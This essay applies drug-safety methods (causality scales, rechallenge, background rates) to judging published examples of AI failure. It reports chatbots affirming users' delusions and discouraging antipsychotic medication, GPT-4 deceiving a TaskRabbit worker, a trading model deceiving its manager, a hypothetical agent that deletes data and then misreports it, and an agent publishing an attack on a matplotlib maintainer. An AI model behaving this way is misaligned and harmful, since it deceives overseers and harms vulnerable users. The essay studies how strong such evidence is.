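# Judging examples of AI failure with the methods of drug safety: what transfers and what does not

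## How drug safety reasons from single cases

Pharmacovigilance is the detection, assessment and prevention of harms from medicines, mainly after the medicines reach the market. Much of its evidence comes from spontaneous reports, which are unsolicited accounts of suspected harm from ordinary use that doctors, pharmacists and patients send to a regulator or manufacturer. Doctors also publish such accounts in medical journals as case reports. A typical account describes one person who took a drug and then fell ill. Britain has collected spontaneous reports systematically since 1964, and the field has had decades to learn what a single case can establish.

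Failures of AI models often come to light when someone publishes a transcript in which, for example, a chatbot encourages a delusion or a software agent deletes a customer's data. Readers then have to decide what the transcript shows. It may show only that such a failure can happen, but people often conclude that it happens frequently, that the fault lies in the model rather than the instructions, or that the next model will do the same. Drug safety has rules for drawing conclusions like these from a case. But each rule developed under some practical constraint, and is worth borrowing only where that constraint, or a similar one, also applies to AI.

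### Why trials are not enough

Manufacturers test a new medicine in clinical trials before it goes on sale, but these trials are often small. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) covers the 498 new medicines that the European Union approved between 2011 and 2023. The median number of people who had taken the medicine before approval was 1,787, or 333 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. About half of all the medicines were approved after fewer than 1,000 people had taken them.

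If a drug seriously harms one user in 10,000, the chance that 1,787 people include no case is (1 − 1/10,000)^1,787, or about 84%. A manufacturer would need to test roughly 30,000 people for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and could easily attribute a single case to bad luck. Trials are also short. Under the international guideline on drugs for long-term use, 300 people should take the drug for six months and 100 for a year, so a harm that takes two years to develop will usually appear only after approval.

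Once a drug is on sale, far more people take it than in trials, they take it for longer, and they include patients who have other illnesses or take other medicines. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* (Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja, 2024) gives these as the reasons why monitoring after approval can detect harms that trials miss. But this variety also makes it harder to tell why a particular patient fell ill, because the cause may be the disease under treatment, another drug or something unrelated.

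The direct way to find out whether a drug harmed a patient would be to give it again and watch. No doctor will do that if the first dose ended in liver failure. WHO-UMC, the World Health Organization's collaborating centre for drug monitoring in Uppsala, describes such re-exposure as "rarely ethically justified". Drug safety researchers therefore have to learn what they can from cases they did not arrange and mostly cannot repeat.

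### From report to signal to verdict

In July 2023 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) announced a review of the GLP-1 drugs, a class of medicines for diabetes and weight loss that includes Ozempic and Wegovy (EMA, 2023). Iceland's medicines agency had raised reports of suicidal thoughts and self-injury in people who took two of them, liraglutide and semaglutide. The authorities were soon analysing about 150 possible cases.

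In drug safety, a signal is information that suggests a possible new link between a product and a harm, strong enough to investigate but not yet confirmed. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* (Hammad, Afsar and colleagues, 2023) uses a formal definition, which requires the link to be "of sufficient likelihood to justify verificatory action". According to *Clinical assessment*, the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's account of its procedure, a signal typically takes more than one case, and assessors judge the series as a whole and search the literature before announcing a signal.

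Regulators relied mostly on other kinds of evidence to check the concern. EMA's safety committee asked the manufacturers for more data and looked at two studies of electronic health records. EMA's *Meeting highlights from the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) 8-11 April 2024* (2024) record its conclusion that the available evidence did not support a causal link. The US regulator, the FDA (2026), pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients, because single trials contained too few cases to show much. It also compared intentional self-harm among 2.2 million people with diabetes who had newly started either a GLP-1 drug or a drug of another class. Neither analysis found an increased risk. In January 2026 the FDA asked manufacturers to remove the suicide warning from the labels of three weight-loss drugs. The warning had been there since the drugs were approved,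 because of experience with older weight-loss medicines.

The patients in the 150 reports may well have had the thoughts they described, but the studies found that such thoughts were no more frequent on the drug than on a placebo or another treatment. In drug safety, the background rate is how often an event would occur without the suspected cause.

A 1999 vaccine scare shows how assessors use the background rate and how it can mislead them. CDC, the American public-health agency, had 15 reports of intussusception, an obstruction in which the bowel folds in on itself, among infants who had received a new rotavirus vaccine. Infants also develop the condition without any vaccine, and in New York the rate before the vaccine was 51 hospital cases per 100,000 infant-years. Doctors had given an estimated 1.5 million doses, so the first week after each dose adds up to 1.5 million infant-weeks, or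 about 29,000 infant-years. At the New York rate, about 15 cases would be expected in that time. CDC itself estimated that 14 to 16 cases would occur by chance in the week after a dose.

That comparison gave no sign of a problem. But the 15 were only the reported cases, while the 14 to 16 were all the cases expected by chance. As the State of Oregon noted, a passive system is likely to receive fewer reports than there are events, so there might have been many more cases. Investigators checked the records of a Californian health plan and began a study across several states. The link turned out to be real. *Revised World Health Organization (WHO)'s causality assessment of adverse events following immunization* (Puliyel and Naik, 2018) cites CDC's estimate of one or two extra cases per 10,000 vaccinated infants. A trial programme of ordinary size would have had little chance of detecting a risk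 that small. CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* traces the decision back to those 15 reports. About 150 reports of suicidal thoughts had led to nothing, so the number of reports is a poor guide to which signals are true.

### Grading one case

Two observations help regulators more than most in telling a strong report from a weak one. Dechallenge means withdrawing the suspected cause to see whether the harm stops, and rechallenge means giving it again to see whether the harm returns. Hammad and colleagues count a positive rechallenge among the strongest evidence in drug safety, as long as the diagnosis is secure and nothing else could explain the relapse. They rank dechallenge lower because many conditions come and go on their own. If the doctor stops the drug and treats the symptoms on the same day, nobody can tell which helped.

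WHO-UMC uses these observations, along with timing and alternative causes, to sort reports into six categories. A report is "certain" if the timing is plausible, no other disease or drug can explain the event, the recovery after withdrawal makes pharmacological sense, and the event is specific enough to recognise as a drug effect. It also needs a satisfactory rechallenge, unless the other evidence is already convincing. A report is "probable" if the timing and recovery are reasonable and other causes are unlikely. It is "possible" if another disease or drug could explain the event just as well, or if nobody knows what happened after the patient stopped taking the drug. It is "unlikely" if the timing is wrong or another explanation fits better. The last two categories are for reports that await more data and reports that nobody can judge.

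Most reports are classed as "possible" or "probable". A headache can never count as "certain", even if it came back on rechallenge, because that category requires a more specific event.

*A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions* (Naranjo, Busto and colleagues, 1981) turned much the same considerations into ten questions with points. The table gives the points as listed in LiverTox, an American government reference on drug-induced liver injury. "Do not know" always scores zero. The last column scores a real case of a cancer patient who received immunotherapy and developed polymyalgia or something very like it. Polymyalgia is an inflammatory illness with pain and stiffness around the shoulders and hips. Bernier reported the case, and a review, *Polymyalgia Rheumatica (PMR) and Polymyalgia Rheumatica-like (PMR-like) Manifestations in Cancer Patients*, graded it item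 by item.

| Question | Yes | No | Bernier's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Do conclusive earlier reports of this reaction exist? | +1 | 0 | Yes, +1 |
| 2. Did the event come after the drug? | +2 | −1 | Yes, +2 |
| 3. Did it improve after withdrawal or a specific antagonist? | +1 | 0 | Yes, +1 |
| 4. Did it return on re-exposure? | +2 | −1 | No re-exposure, 0 |
| 5. Could other causes have produced it? | −1 | +2 | No, +2 |
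| 6. Did it return on placebo? | −1 | +1 | No placebo, 0 |
| 7. Did tests find the drug at toxic levels? | +1 | 0 | No, 0 |
| 8. Did severity follow the dose? | +1 | 0 | Dose unchanged, 0 |
| 9. Had the patient reacted to a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | No, 0 |
| 10. Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | Yes, +1 |
| Total | | | 7 |

A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". Bernier's case scores 7, which makes it "probable", and four of those points come from timing and the exclusion of other causes. The point for question 3 is questionable because the patient stopped the drug and also received an antagonist, but the case would still be "probable" without it. A positive rechallenge would have raised the total to 9, making the case "definite". A negative one would have lowered it to 6, still "probable", which seems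 high when the best available test has given evidence against the drug as the cause.

The scale's instructions also allow an assessor to answer "yes" to question 4, and award the two points, without a rechallenge if the link is already well known and ethical or clinical reasons forbid one.

Naranjo and colleagues tested their points-based questionnaire by asking two physicians and four pharmacists to classify 63 published cases. Pairs of raters agreed on 41% to 57% of the cases when they used the usual definitions, and on 83% to 92% when they used the questionnaire. The researchers acknowledge that raters can agree and all be wrong, and that no independent standard exists to check them against. Agreement was lower in a Spanish study cited by LiverTox, in which two reviewers applied the scale to 225 cases of suspected liver injury and agreed on only 45%. WHO-UMC says its own system can reduce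 disagreement between assessors but cannot prove a connection or give a numerical probability of one.

### Cases that settle causation alone

Some cases are stronger evidence than these scales allow. In *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, Aronson and Hauben (2006) argue that a well-documented report can sometimes establish cause by itself, without rechallenge or a formal study. They describe four kinds of such reports.

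In one kind of case, the lesion is made of the drug. For example, a patient taking triamterene passes a kidney stone, and analysis shows that the stone consists wholly or mainly of triamterene. If the stone contains only a little of the drug, it may have formed anyway, and the drug may have settled on it without causing it.

In another kind of case, the place or pattern of the injury points to the drug as the cause. For example, when chemotherapy leaks out of a vein during an infusion, it damages the tissue around the needle, and a doctor can identify the cause with little or no statistical evidence.

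A third kind depends on a test that reproduces the damage under controlled conditions. Carbamazepine, for example, can make skin sensitive to light. To show this in one patient, a doctor applies the drug to some patches of skin and an inactive base to others, then exposes some of each to ultraviolet light. If the skin reacts only where it received both the drug and the light, the reaction is hard to explain in any other way. However, the test can miss true cases, and irritation can sometimes look like a positive result.

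The fourth kind is infection. BCG vaccine contains live bacteria. If a patient develops sepsis after treatment with it and the laboratory finds the same organism in the patient's blood, the source is clear.

In all four, the evidence is a physical trace or a controlled test, whereas the usual scales rely on the order of events. Such cases are the best reason to reject the claim that anecdotes prove nothing. Aronson and Hauben add that independent studies would still be needed to quantify the risk. A stone made of triamterene proves that the drug can form stones and that it did so in this patient, but it does not show how many users will ever have one.

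### What became of published reports

Most reports include no physical evidence, such as a stone, to analyse. In *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, Venning (1982) looked up the first reports of suspected reactions printed in four leading medical journals in 1963 and checked how well they had held up 18 years later. Of the 52 reports, five came from deliberate studies and 47 were anecdotes.

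Venning judged 28 of the anecdotes convincing on their own evidence. Half of these described immediate reactions, reactions at the site of application, or known reactions to a new form of an old drug. Of the other 14, five were supported by a rechallenge and eight by known pharmacology. The last described five patients who developed Fanconi syndrome, an uncommon kidney disorder, after taking tetracycline that had degraded. The disorder and the exposure were both so unusual that five cases left little doubt that they were linked.

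The remaining 19 anecdotes needed verification. After 18 years seven had received it.

Of the 47 anecdotes, 35 (74%) counted as correct, but among the 19 that were not convincing on their own, the share was 7 (37%). The 74% figure should be treated with some caution because nobody independently verified the 28 convincing reports. Venning accepted them on criteria drawn up for the purpose, and suggested testing the criteria on a larger set. The 12 unverified reports may not all have been false. Eight concerned rare conditions, mostly blood disorders, and may have been false alarms or real reactions too infrequent to appear in print again. The other four concerned common conditions, such as hair loss in women on the contraceptive pill. More reports of hair loss followed, but Venning did not count them as confirmation because many women lose hair without taking the pill. Even true alarms took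 a long time to confirm. A 1963 report linked the pill to heart attacks, but the link was not generally accepted until 13 years later.

Loke, Price and colleagues (2006), in *Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, reached a gloomier result with reports from 1997. Of 63 suspected reactions in five journals, 52 had received no detailed evaluation by 2003, and controlled studies supported only three. Official drug information still included some of the unconfirmed reactions. One British reference work had added 15 suspected reactions and another had added seven, but only one addition in each had been confirmed.

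Venning's figure of 35 in 47 and Loke and colleagues' figure of 3 in 63 differ so widely because the two reviews counted different things. Venning counted a report as correct if its own contents were convincing, while Loke and colleagues looked for later studies. A convincing report, such as one of a kidney stone made of triamterene, might never have prompted a later study, so the "never evaluated" group includes obviously true reports as well as false and forgotten ones.

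Russmann (2006), in *Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions do what they are supposed to do*, objected that the survey had judged case reports by the wrong standard. Case reports are meant to raise suspicions early and at almost no cost, and they cannot supply proof or a risk estimate. That seems right, but a suspicion is only useful if someone investigates it, and Russmann agreed that more effort should go into following signals up. There is little sign that this has happened. When Loke and colleagues returned to the subject in 2024, they traced 56 new signals that researchers had extracted statistically from databases of reports, and found that later studies had confirmed none of them.

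### The constraints behind the habits

Drug safety reviewers grade cases by timing, by what happened after the drug was stopped, and by whether other causes can be excluded. They rely on this evidence because rechallenge, which means giving the patient the drug again, might cause injury and is rarely done. Even when rechallenge is permitted, the patient is in a different state than at the first exposure, because nobody can copy a patient or restore one to an earlier state.

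Because reporting is passive, regulators treat reports as grounds for suspicion and do not calculate rates from them. They do not know how many cases went unreported or how many people took the drug and stayed well. Comparison with a background rate partly helps, as the rotavirus episode showed, but regulators need trials and health records to establish how often a harm occurs.

Assessors also assume that the case arose in ordinary use. Naranjo and colleagues limit their definition of an adverse reaction to doses that people take for prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and exclude poisoning and drug abuse. In ordinary use, nobody is trying to cause the reaction, so a confirmed case has some bearing on other patients, and the usual scales have no question about how many people someone tried the drug on, or how strange a regimen someone devised, before the harm appeared.

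Waiting for more evidence depends on the product staying the same. Venning could wait 18 years for evidence on amitriptyline because a tablet from 1981 contained the same molecule as one from 1963, so assessors could combine reports from both years. When the product does change, as with the degraded tetracycline or a contaminated batch of vaccine, assessors name the batch or the formulation instead of the drug.

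AI models differ on each of these points, and the comparison requires a few terms. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training. A model version is one fixed set of weights, and a company may serve several versions under the same product name. The context is everything the model receives before it acts: the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages, documents, tools and the earlier turns of the conversation. The model uses the context to compute a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software usually picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because of this random picking, called sampling, the same model version in the same context can produce a harmless answer on one run and a harmful one on the next.

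## Deciding what is the patient, what is the drug and what the example claims

A report of a suspected drug reaction makes clear which is the drug and which is the patient, but the investigator of an AI failure has to choose which role the model plays. If the model is the patient, the context is the exposure and the bad output is the symptom. If the model is the drug, its users are the patients and any harm they suffer is the reaction.

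Suppose a chatbot assures a man that he is a prophet, and a week later he enters a psychiatric ward. We treat the model as the patient if we ask why it told him this, and as the drug if we ask whether the conversation made him ill. Answering one question may not help answer the other. The model might flatter thousands of people in this way without making them ill, and this man might have been falling ill before the conversation.

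| | Model as patient | Model as drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | One model version | A user |
| Exposure | The context | Conversations with the model |
| Event | A bad output or action | Illness, injury or loss |
| Background rate | How often the model does this without the suspected part of the context | How often people come to this harm without the model |
| Rechallenge | Running the same context again | The user going back to the chatbot |
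| Usually easy | Showing that the model produced the output | Showing that the person came to harm |
| Usually hard | Finding what in the model and context produced it, and how far it generalises | Showing that the model caused the harm |

### The model as the patient

Drug assessors have to infer from timing and recovery that a tablet caused a rash. The software around a model can log the context and the output. A complete log shows directly that the model wrote the sentence or issued the command, so attribution in this narrow sense is usually easy.

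Working out why the model did it is much harder. A context may run to tens of thousands of words, and the cause could be a line in the system prompt, something the user wrote an hour earlier, a document the model had just opened, or a combination of these. Training may also have left a tendency that many contexts trigger, and random sampling affects the output too.

Several of the ten questions that Naranjo and colleagues ask about a drug reaction also apply to AI failures. Asking whether other causes could have produced the reaction becomes asking whether something else in the context could have produced the failure. The counterpart of a placebo is the same context with the suspected passage replaced by something neutral, and the counterpart of a dose is a stronger or weaker wording. The background rate also matters. If a coding agent deletes files in 2% of runs whether or not the system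 prompt mentions a deadline, the deadline does not explain the deletions.

Even a confirmed cause may not generalize. An investigator who has shown that the deadline matters still does not know whether other kinds of pressure would have the same effect, or whether the agent would delete files in a different kind of task.

### Copies of a model are not separate patients

A company may run thousands of copies of one model version at the same time. These copies count as one patient observed many times, rather than as thousands of patients, because they have identical weights. Given the same context, they compute practically the same probabilities and differ only in the random draws.

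If 300 of 1,000 runs fail, the failure rate is 30%, give or take about three percentage points. That estimate applies only to the model version and context tested. For a claim about language models in general, the number of different models tested matters far more than the number of runs.

Survey statisticians have a formula for this problem. If a study has *n* runs, with *m* runs for each model, the runs count as about *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent observations, where *ρ* is the correlation between two runs of the same model. It is 0 if it makes no difference which model is running, and 1 if each model always fails or never does. If three models have 1,000 runs each and *ρ* is 0.5, the 3,000 runs count as about six independent observations, and a million more runs of the same models would not raise the number above six. Even six is an overestimate, because the formula treats the models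 as unrelated, but companies train their models on much of the same text.

The participants in a drug trial differ in their genes, illnesses and habits, so a reaction that appears in many of them is probably evidence about the drug. Copies of a model are identical, so they cannot provide that kind of evidence. One advantage is that a weakness found in one copy is present in every other copy of that version, whereas a doctor who finds an allergy in one patient cannot assume that the next patient has it.

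When the model is the drug, the patients are its users, so ten users who develop delusions count as ten patients, even if they all talked to the same version. Rerunning one user's conversation ten times adds no patients.

### The model as the drug

Most proposals to borrow from drug safety treat the AI system as the drug. In *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, Balendran and three co-authors want to adapt five practices: evaluation after approval, case reporting, standard terminology, causality assessment, and warning doctors and patients about known incidents. They argue that incidents after deployment are not uncommon and remain hard to prevent, and that drug safety already has mature methods for handling them. They credit P. J. Embi with coining "algorithmovigilance" in 2021 for the monitoring of AI systems in healthcare, but their abstract extends the aim beyond healthcare.

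The comparison works well for reports of delusions in people who use chatbots heavily. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes Ms A, a 26-year-old medical professional with depression, anxiety and ADHD but no history of psychosis. After a 36-hour sleep deficit while on call, she began using GPT-4o, then the model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, to find out whether her brother, who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. ChatGPT warned that it could not replace him, but also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. It later wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." She was in a psychiatric hospital several hours later.

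Her doctors withheld her stimulant medication, reduced her antidepressant and gave her antipsychotics, and the delusions went away. After she left hospital, her psychiatrist stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant. She started using ChatGPT again and, three months after the first episode, she slept badly around a flight and the delusions returned.

Several things changed at once at each step of this apparent dechallenge and rechallenge. The "drug" had changed too, because her account had been upgraded automatically to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Pierre and colleagues say the second episode arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement and accept that its role may have been "more coincidental than causal".

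On the Naranjo scale, the case would get two points for timing and one because hospital staff observed the delusions. It would lose one because other causes could explain them, leaving a total of 2, which means "possible". An assessor who counted the relapse as a positive rechallenge would reach 4, which is still "possible".

Drug assessors rarely have evidence like the chat log. After reading it, Pierre and colleagues concluded that the chatbot had "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in the delusions. The log supports the view that ChatGPT helped shape what Ms A believed. It is weaker evidence that she would have stayed well without ChatGPT, because people who become psychotic have long built their delusions around the technology of their time.

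A second report includes more of the conversation and a stronger alternative cause. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, treated a man in his thirties who had taken psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event and then slept about five hours in six nights. When he asked GPT-4o whether he had "completed life", it replied that he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment". His doctors made "no ChatGPT" part of his care plan, and he recovered. But they also gave him an antipsychotic and sleeping tablets, and he had stopped taking recreational drugs. Shah and Morrin call the chatbot's contribution speculative and consider the recreational drugs the more likely cause.

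The same case includes a second harm with a much shorter causal path. In the emergency department the man refused the antipsychotic olanzapine, citing the chatbot's advice as a reason, and the transcript shows that GPT-4o had discouraged him from taking it. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a similar case in a 19-year-old who was already being treated for psychosis when he began spending most evenings with a chatbot he called Noah, which encouraged him to skip doses. Because his heavy chatbot use began after the diagnosis, it is a poor explanation for the original illness, but it may well explain why the tablets did so little. It therefore helps to name the harm precisely before asking what caused it.

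A 2025 poisoning case also has two separable steps. *His psychosis was a mystery—until doctors learned about ChatGPT's health advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man whose hallucinations and paranoia were caused by bromide poisoning. The poisoning resulted from a health experiment he had begun after consulting ChatGPT. Doctors can explain how bromide produced the psychosis, but an investigator would need to read the conversation to find out how far ChatGPT was responsible for the experiment.

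None of these reports can show how often chatbots make people ill. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 mental-health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. They found 28 (0.013%) whose chatbot use had apparently worsened a psychosis. The chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms in 18 of these patients, and to have set off symptoms in only three who were previously healthy. Clinicians record only what they ask about or happen to hear, so the true number may be higher.

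Bergson and colleagues regard their figure as consistent with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Neither number seems strong enough to support that view. Their figure is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's is a share of ChatGPT users in a single week. Neither has a comparison group of similar people who do not use chatbots. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and many of them would become psychotic or manic in any given week even if ChatGPT were harmless. Comparison groups allowed regulators to drop the suicide warning from weight-loss drugs, and research on chatbots and psychosis needs them too.

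The methods of drug safety apply well to harms of this kind, but exposure is harder to define. Every tablet in a packet contains the same substance, while a chatbot writes something different for each user. "Exposed to ChatGPT" could describe someone who searched for recipes or someone who spent a week exchanging messages about enlightenment, so a study that records only whether people used a chatbot may miss the content that matters.

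### Five claims that one example may have to carry

People who share a transcript of an AI failure often make several claims at once. Suppose a coding agent deletes a customer's database and then reports that the data is safe. The table lists the conclusions someone might draw and the evidence each one needs.

| Claim | In this example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour exists | A model has done this at least once | One authentic record |
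| It recurs | The same version does it again in the same context | Reruns of that context |
| It has a given cause | A deadline in the system prompt brings it out | Runs with and without the deadline |
| It is common in use | Customers often lose data this way | A count over a representative sample of real uses |
| It persists | The next version does it too | Tests of the next version |

Rerunning one fixed context gives a within-context rate, the share of those runs that fail. A claim that the behaviour is common in use is about the deployment rate, the share of real uses that fail across all the contexts users bring. The two rates can be very different. If a model fails in 60% of reruns of some context, but users bring that context only once in 10 million uses, that context accounts for six failures in every 100 million uses. A headline of "60%" would mislead a customer who wanted to know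 how likely she was to lose her data.

One claim can also be true while the next is false. For example, a behaviour can recur reliably without anyone knowing why, and a well-understood behaviour can disappear with the next version.

The word "can" is also ambiguous. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) separates capability, whether a system is able to do something, from propensity, its tendency to try. A model that lies when told to has shown a capability, but an example of propensity needs a context that did not ask for the lie.

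### When one example is enough

A single case can establish an existence claim, the most modest of the five, as Aronson and Hauben's triamterene kidney stone does for a drug. The nearest AI equivalent is a complete log of what the model received and did, kept by someone with no stake in what it shows.

Even with such a log, the claim has to include the conditions under which the behavior occurred. A language model gives almost every token some probability, so almost any sentence could eventually appear, and a user can always tell the model to write one. It is therefore hardly worth proving that a model can write "I hate humans". A claim worth proving is that an agent deleted files in an ordinary coding session after the user had told it not to.

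Most public examples come with much less than a complete log. Many are screenshots, and anyone can change the text of a web page in a browser before taking one. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collect transcripts from social media, hoping to find "proofs of real-world existence" for behaviours previously seen only in experiments. They trust share links more, which they say cannot be faked. A share link opens a copy of the conversation on the chatbot provider's site.

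A share link is better evidence than a picture, but an authentic conversation can still be incomplete. Shah and Morrin point out that although the patient never asked for flattery in the long transcript they had, he might have asked for it in a separate chat they could not see.

The best-known example of missing context involves GPT-4 and a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. In the usual version, which goes back to the system card that OpenAI published with the model, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve the puzzle, and deceived the worker by pretending to be blind. Summerfield and colleagues add details that are often left out. A researcher, not the model, suggested TaskRabbit, and the researcher browsed the web for GPT-4, which could not do so itself. Nobody has published the prompts or the transcript, so outsiders cannot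 tell whether the researcher also hinted that a lie would help.

These details weaken some versions of the claim more than others. GPT-4 may still have written a false statement to a worker, which would show that it is capable of doing so. It did not think of hiring a human by itself. Whether it lied without encouragement depends on the prompts. A reader who knows only the short version would probably have believed that it did all three.

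Some researchers claim no more than their evidence supports. Summerfield and colleagues quote a study in which a model managing a stock portfolio received an insider tip and sometimes gave its manager a deceptive account of its trading. The researchers presented this single example as "an existence proof" and declined to draw conclusions about how likely the behaviour was in practice. Later readers still cited such work as stronger evidence than it was, which is part of Summerfield and colleagues' complaint.

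### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent seems to have tried to shame a volunteer into accepting its code. The volunteer, Scott Shambaugh, helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. According to Willison (2026), a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small performance improvement for an issue labelled "Good first issue", and Shambaugh closed the proposal. Shambaugh explained in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a post kept in the AI Incident Database, that he closed it because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions and because he had written up the issue to help beginners learn. The account, which also used the name MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice and "gatekeeping".

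Shaffer Shane and colleagues gave this case 8 points out of 9, the highest score among their 698 incidents. They say the agent acted outside its instructions and its owner's intentions. If they are right, the case is good evidence that an agent can attack someone in ordinary use without being told to.

The timing of the account's activity suggests that it was automated. In The Shamblog's *Forensics and More Fallout*, Shambaugh used GitHub records to show that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that the attack appeared eight hours in. A person could hardly have kept up that pace, but the GitHub records would look the same if someone had sent the agent one message during the eighth hour.

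The operator then came forward anonymously. According to The Shamblog's *The Operator Came Forward*, they had set up the agent as a "social experiment" with OpenClaw, software that lets a language model run continuously and use a computer. The operator claimed to have given it very little guidance, mostly in messages such as "you respond, dont ask me", and denied having ordered the attack or read it before publication. But the list of denials includes the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". This is probably a typo for "did not", but it matters because the sentence as written is an admission that the operator directed the agent's responses.

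The operator also published SOUL.md, the file of plain-English instructions that gave the agent its personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to push back when necessary, not to let people "bully or intimidate" it, and not to be "an asshole". Nothing in the file mentions attacking anyone, although it is easy to imagine an agent with these instructions responding badly to a rejection. OpenClaw's default instructions invite the agent to edit the file itself, and the operator did not know when some of the most combative lines had appeared. A later post from the agent contains the same text without its last few lines, but the operator could also upload to the agent's blog, so the two copies are not really independent.

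Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator had ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had written it or prompted it by hand in a chat. These are the estimates of one person, who was also the target, but they are careful. They leave a one-in-four chance that the most interesting claim about the case, that the agent acted without direction, is false. A score of 8 out of 9 seems too high for this evidence, especially since the agent's "intentions" file and the owner's account of it came from the same anonymous person.

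Shambaugh thinks the exact degree of autonomy matters less than people assume. If a human gave the order, harassment has become easy to carry out and hard to trace. If nobody did, agents may harass people on their own. He has a point when it comes to potential victims, but someone who wants to know what models do without being asked has to distinguish between the two explanations.

Treating the model as the patient has another problem here, because nobody knows which model wrote the post. The operator had switched between several models from several companies so that no company could see everything the agent was doing. The public record therefore cannot support a claim about any particular model's tendencies or about whether its successor has improved. Treating the model as the drug is awkward too, because somebody else was using the agent that harmed Shambaugh.

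The operator's computer may have held records of who changed SOUL.md and when, and of what the operator typed during those eight hours. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a tool that could have shown this by combining the OpenClaw installation's logs, session transcripts and configuration changes into one timeline. Shambaugh had only the activity on GitHub and the operator's own account.

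*No One to Blame* (2026), an analysis of accountability in AI systems, used the incident as one of three public sources on OpenClaw and marked conditions it could not find as "not detected" instead of absent. The same caution applies to the attack, because nobody has found an instruction to write it, but outsiders have not been able to look where one would be.

### What a case record should hold

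The gaps in the matplotlib case show roughly what to save when an AI system fails. Most of it takes almost no effort to record at the time, and some of it is impossible to recover a month later.

| What to record | Why | In the matplotlib case |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Otherwise nobody knows which model failed | Unknown; the operator used several |
| Full context, including system prompt, memory, documents and earlier turns | Any part may have contributed | A copy of SOUL.md without its editing history, and a few messages quoted by the operator |
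| Tools and permissions | They determine what the model could do | Partly known: GitHub commands and a blog |
| Settings, such as how random the sampling was | They affect how often the failure appears | Unknown |
| Raw outputs and actions, with times | They show what happened and in what order | Public for GitHub, missing for everything else |
| What humans suggested, approved or did | The CAPTCHA story changes completely with this information | An anonymous denial |
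| How someone found the failure, and after how many attempts | A failure met by chance differs from the worst result of a long search | The target met it in ordinary use |

The usual drug scales have no counterpart to the last item, but people often set out to make an AI system fail. A transcript that took ten thousand attempts to produce can look identical to one produced on the first try.

Surgeons also hold morbidity and mortality conferences, where they review deaths and complications to learn from them without assigning blame. In *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026) propose the same for failures of AI in clinics. They argue that monitoring can reveal a drop in a model's average performance but rarely explains a particular failure, while ordinary safety reports tend to leave out prompts, outputs and model versions. Under their scheme, a clinician records the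 tool's input and output, what a safe answer would have been and what happened next. An investigator then adds the model version, system prompt, settings and logs where possible.

If some of this is missing, Mui and colleagues would continue the review and record the gap as a limitation. That is reasonable for a hospital. In one of their examples, a model recommends refilling a prescription for daily methotrexate, a drug that patients with rheumatoid arthritis should take weekly and that can kill if taken daily. The hospital can add an automatic check on the dosing frequency in methotrexate prescriptions, and the check will help regardless of what caused the mistake. An existence claim is enough to justify the check. A claim that this model is worse than its competitors, or that a certain phrase in the prompt caused the mistake, would need the missing details.

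There is still little evidence that such reviews work. Mui and colleagues tried their classification on five cases, and two clinicians agreed on all 20 judgements, but the raters' initials match those of two of the paper's authors. The forms give "clinician report" as the source of each case, although an appendix explains that all five were generated under one standard system prompt. The forms also have no field for how many prompts the team tried before choosing these five. This hardly matters for demonstrating a form, but someone who found the methotrexate case on its own could easily mistake it for an error from a real clinic.

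The authors also warn that AI failures can be hard to reproduce, because vendors update their systems and hide some of the instructions. But an investigator with a full record and continued access to the same version can restart the conversation from the same point, which Ms A's doctors could not do.

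## Rerunning the failure

Doctors rarely give a patient a suspected drug a second time, but when a patient does take it again, the illness nearly always returns. In *Drug induced pancreatitis*, Wolfe, Kanji and colleagues (2020) gathered 713 published cases in which the author blamed a drug for acute pancreatitis, a sudden and sometimes fatal inflammation of the pancreas. In 523 of them (73%), the patient did not take the drug again, often because the doctors thought it unethical to risk another attack. Of the 190 patients who did, 182 (96%) relapsed.

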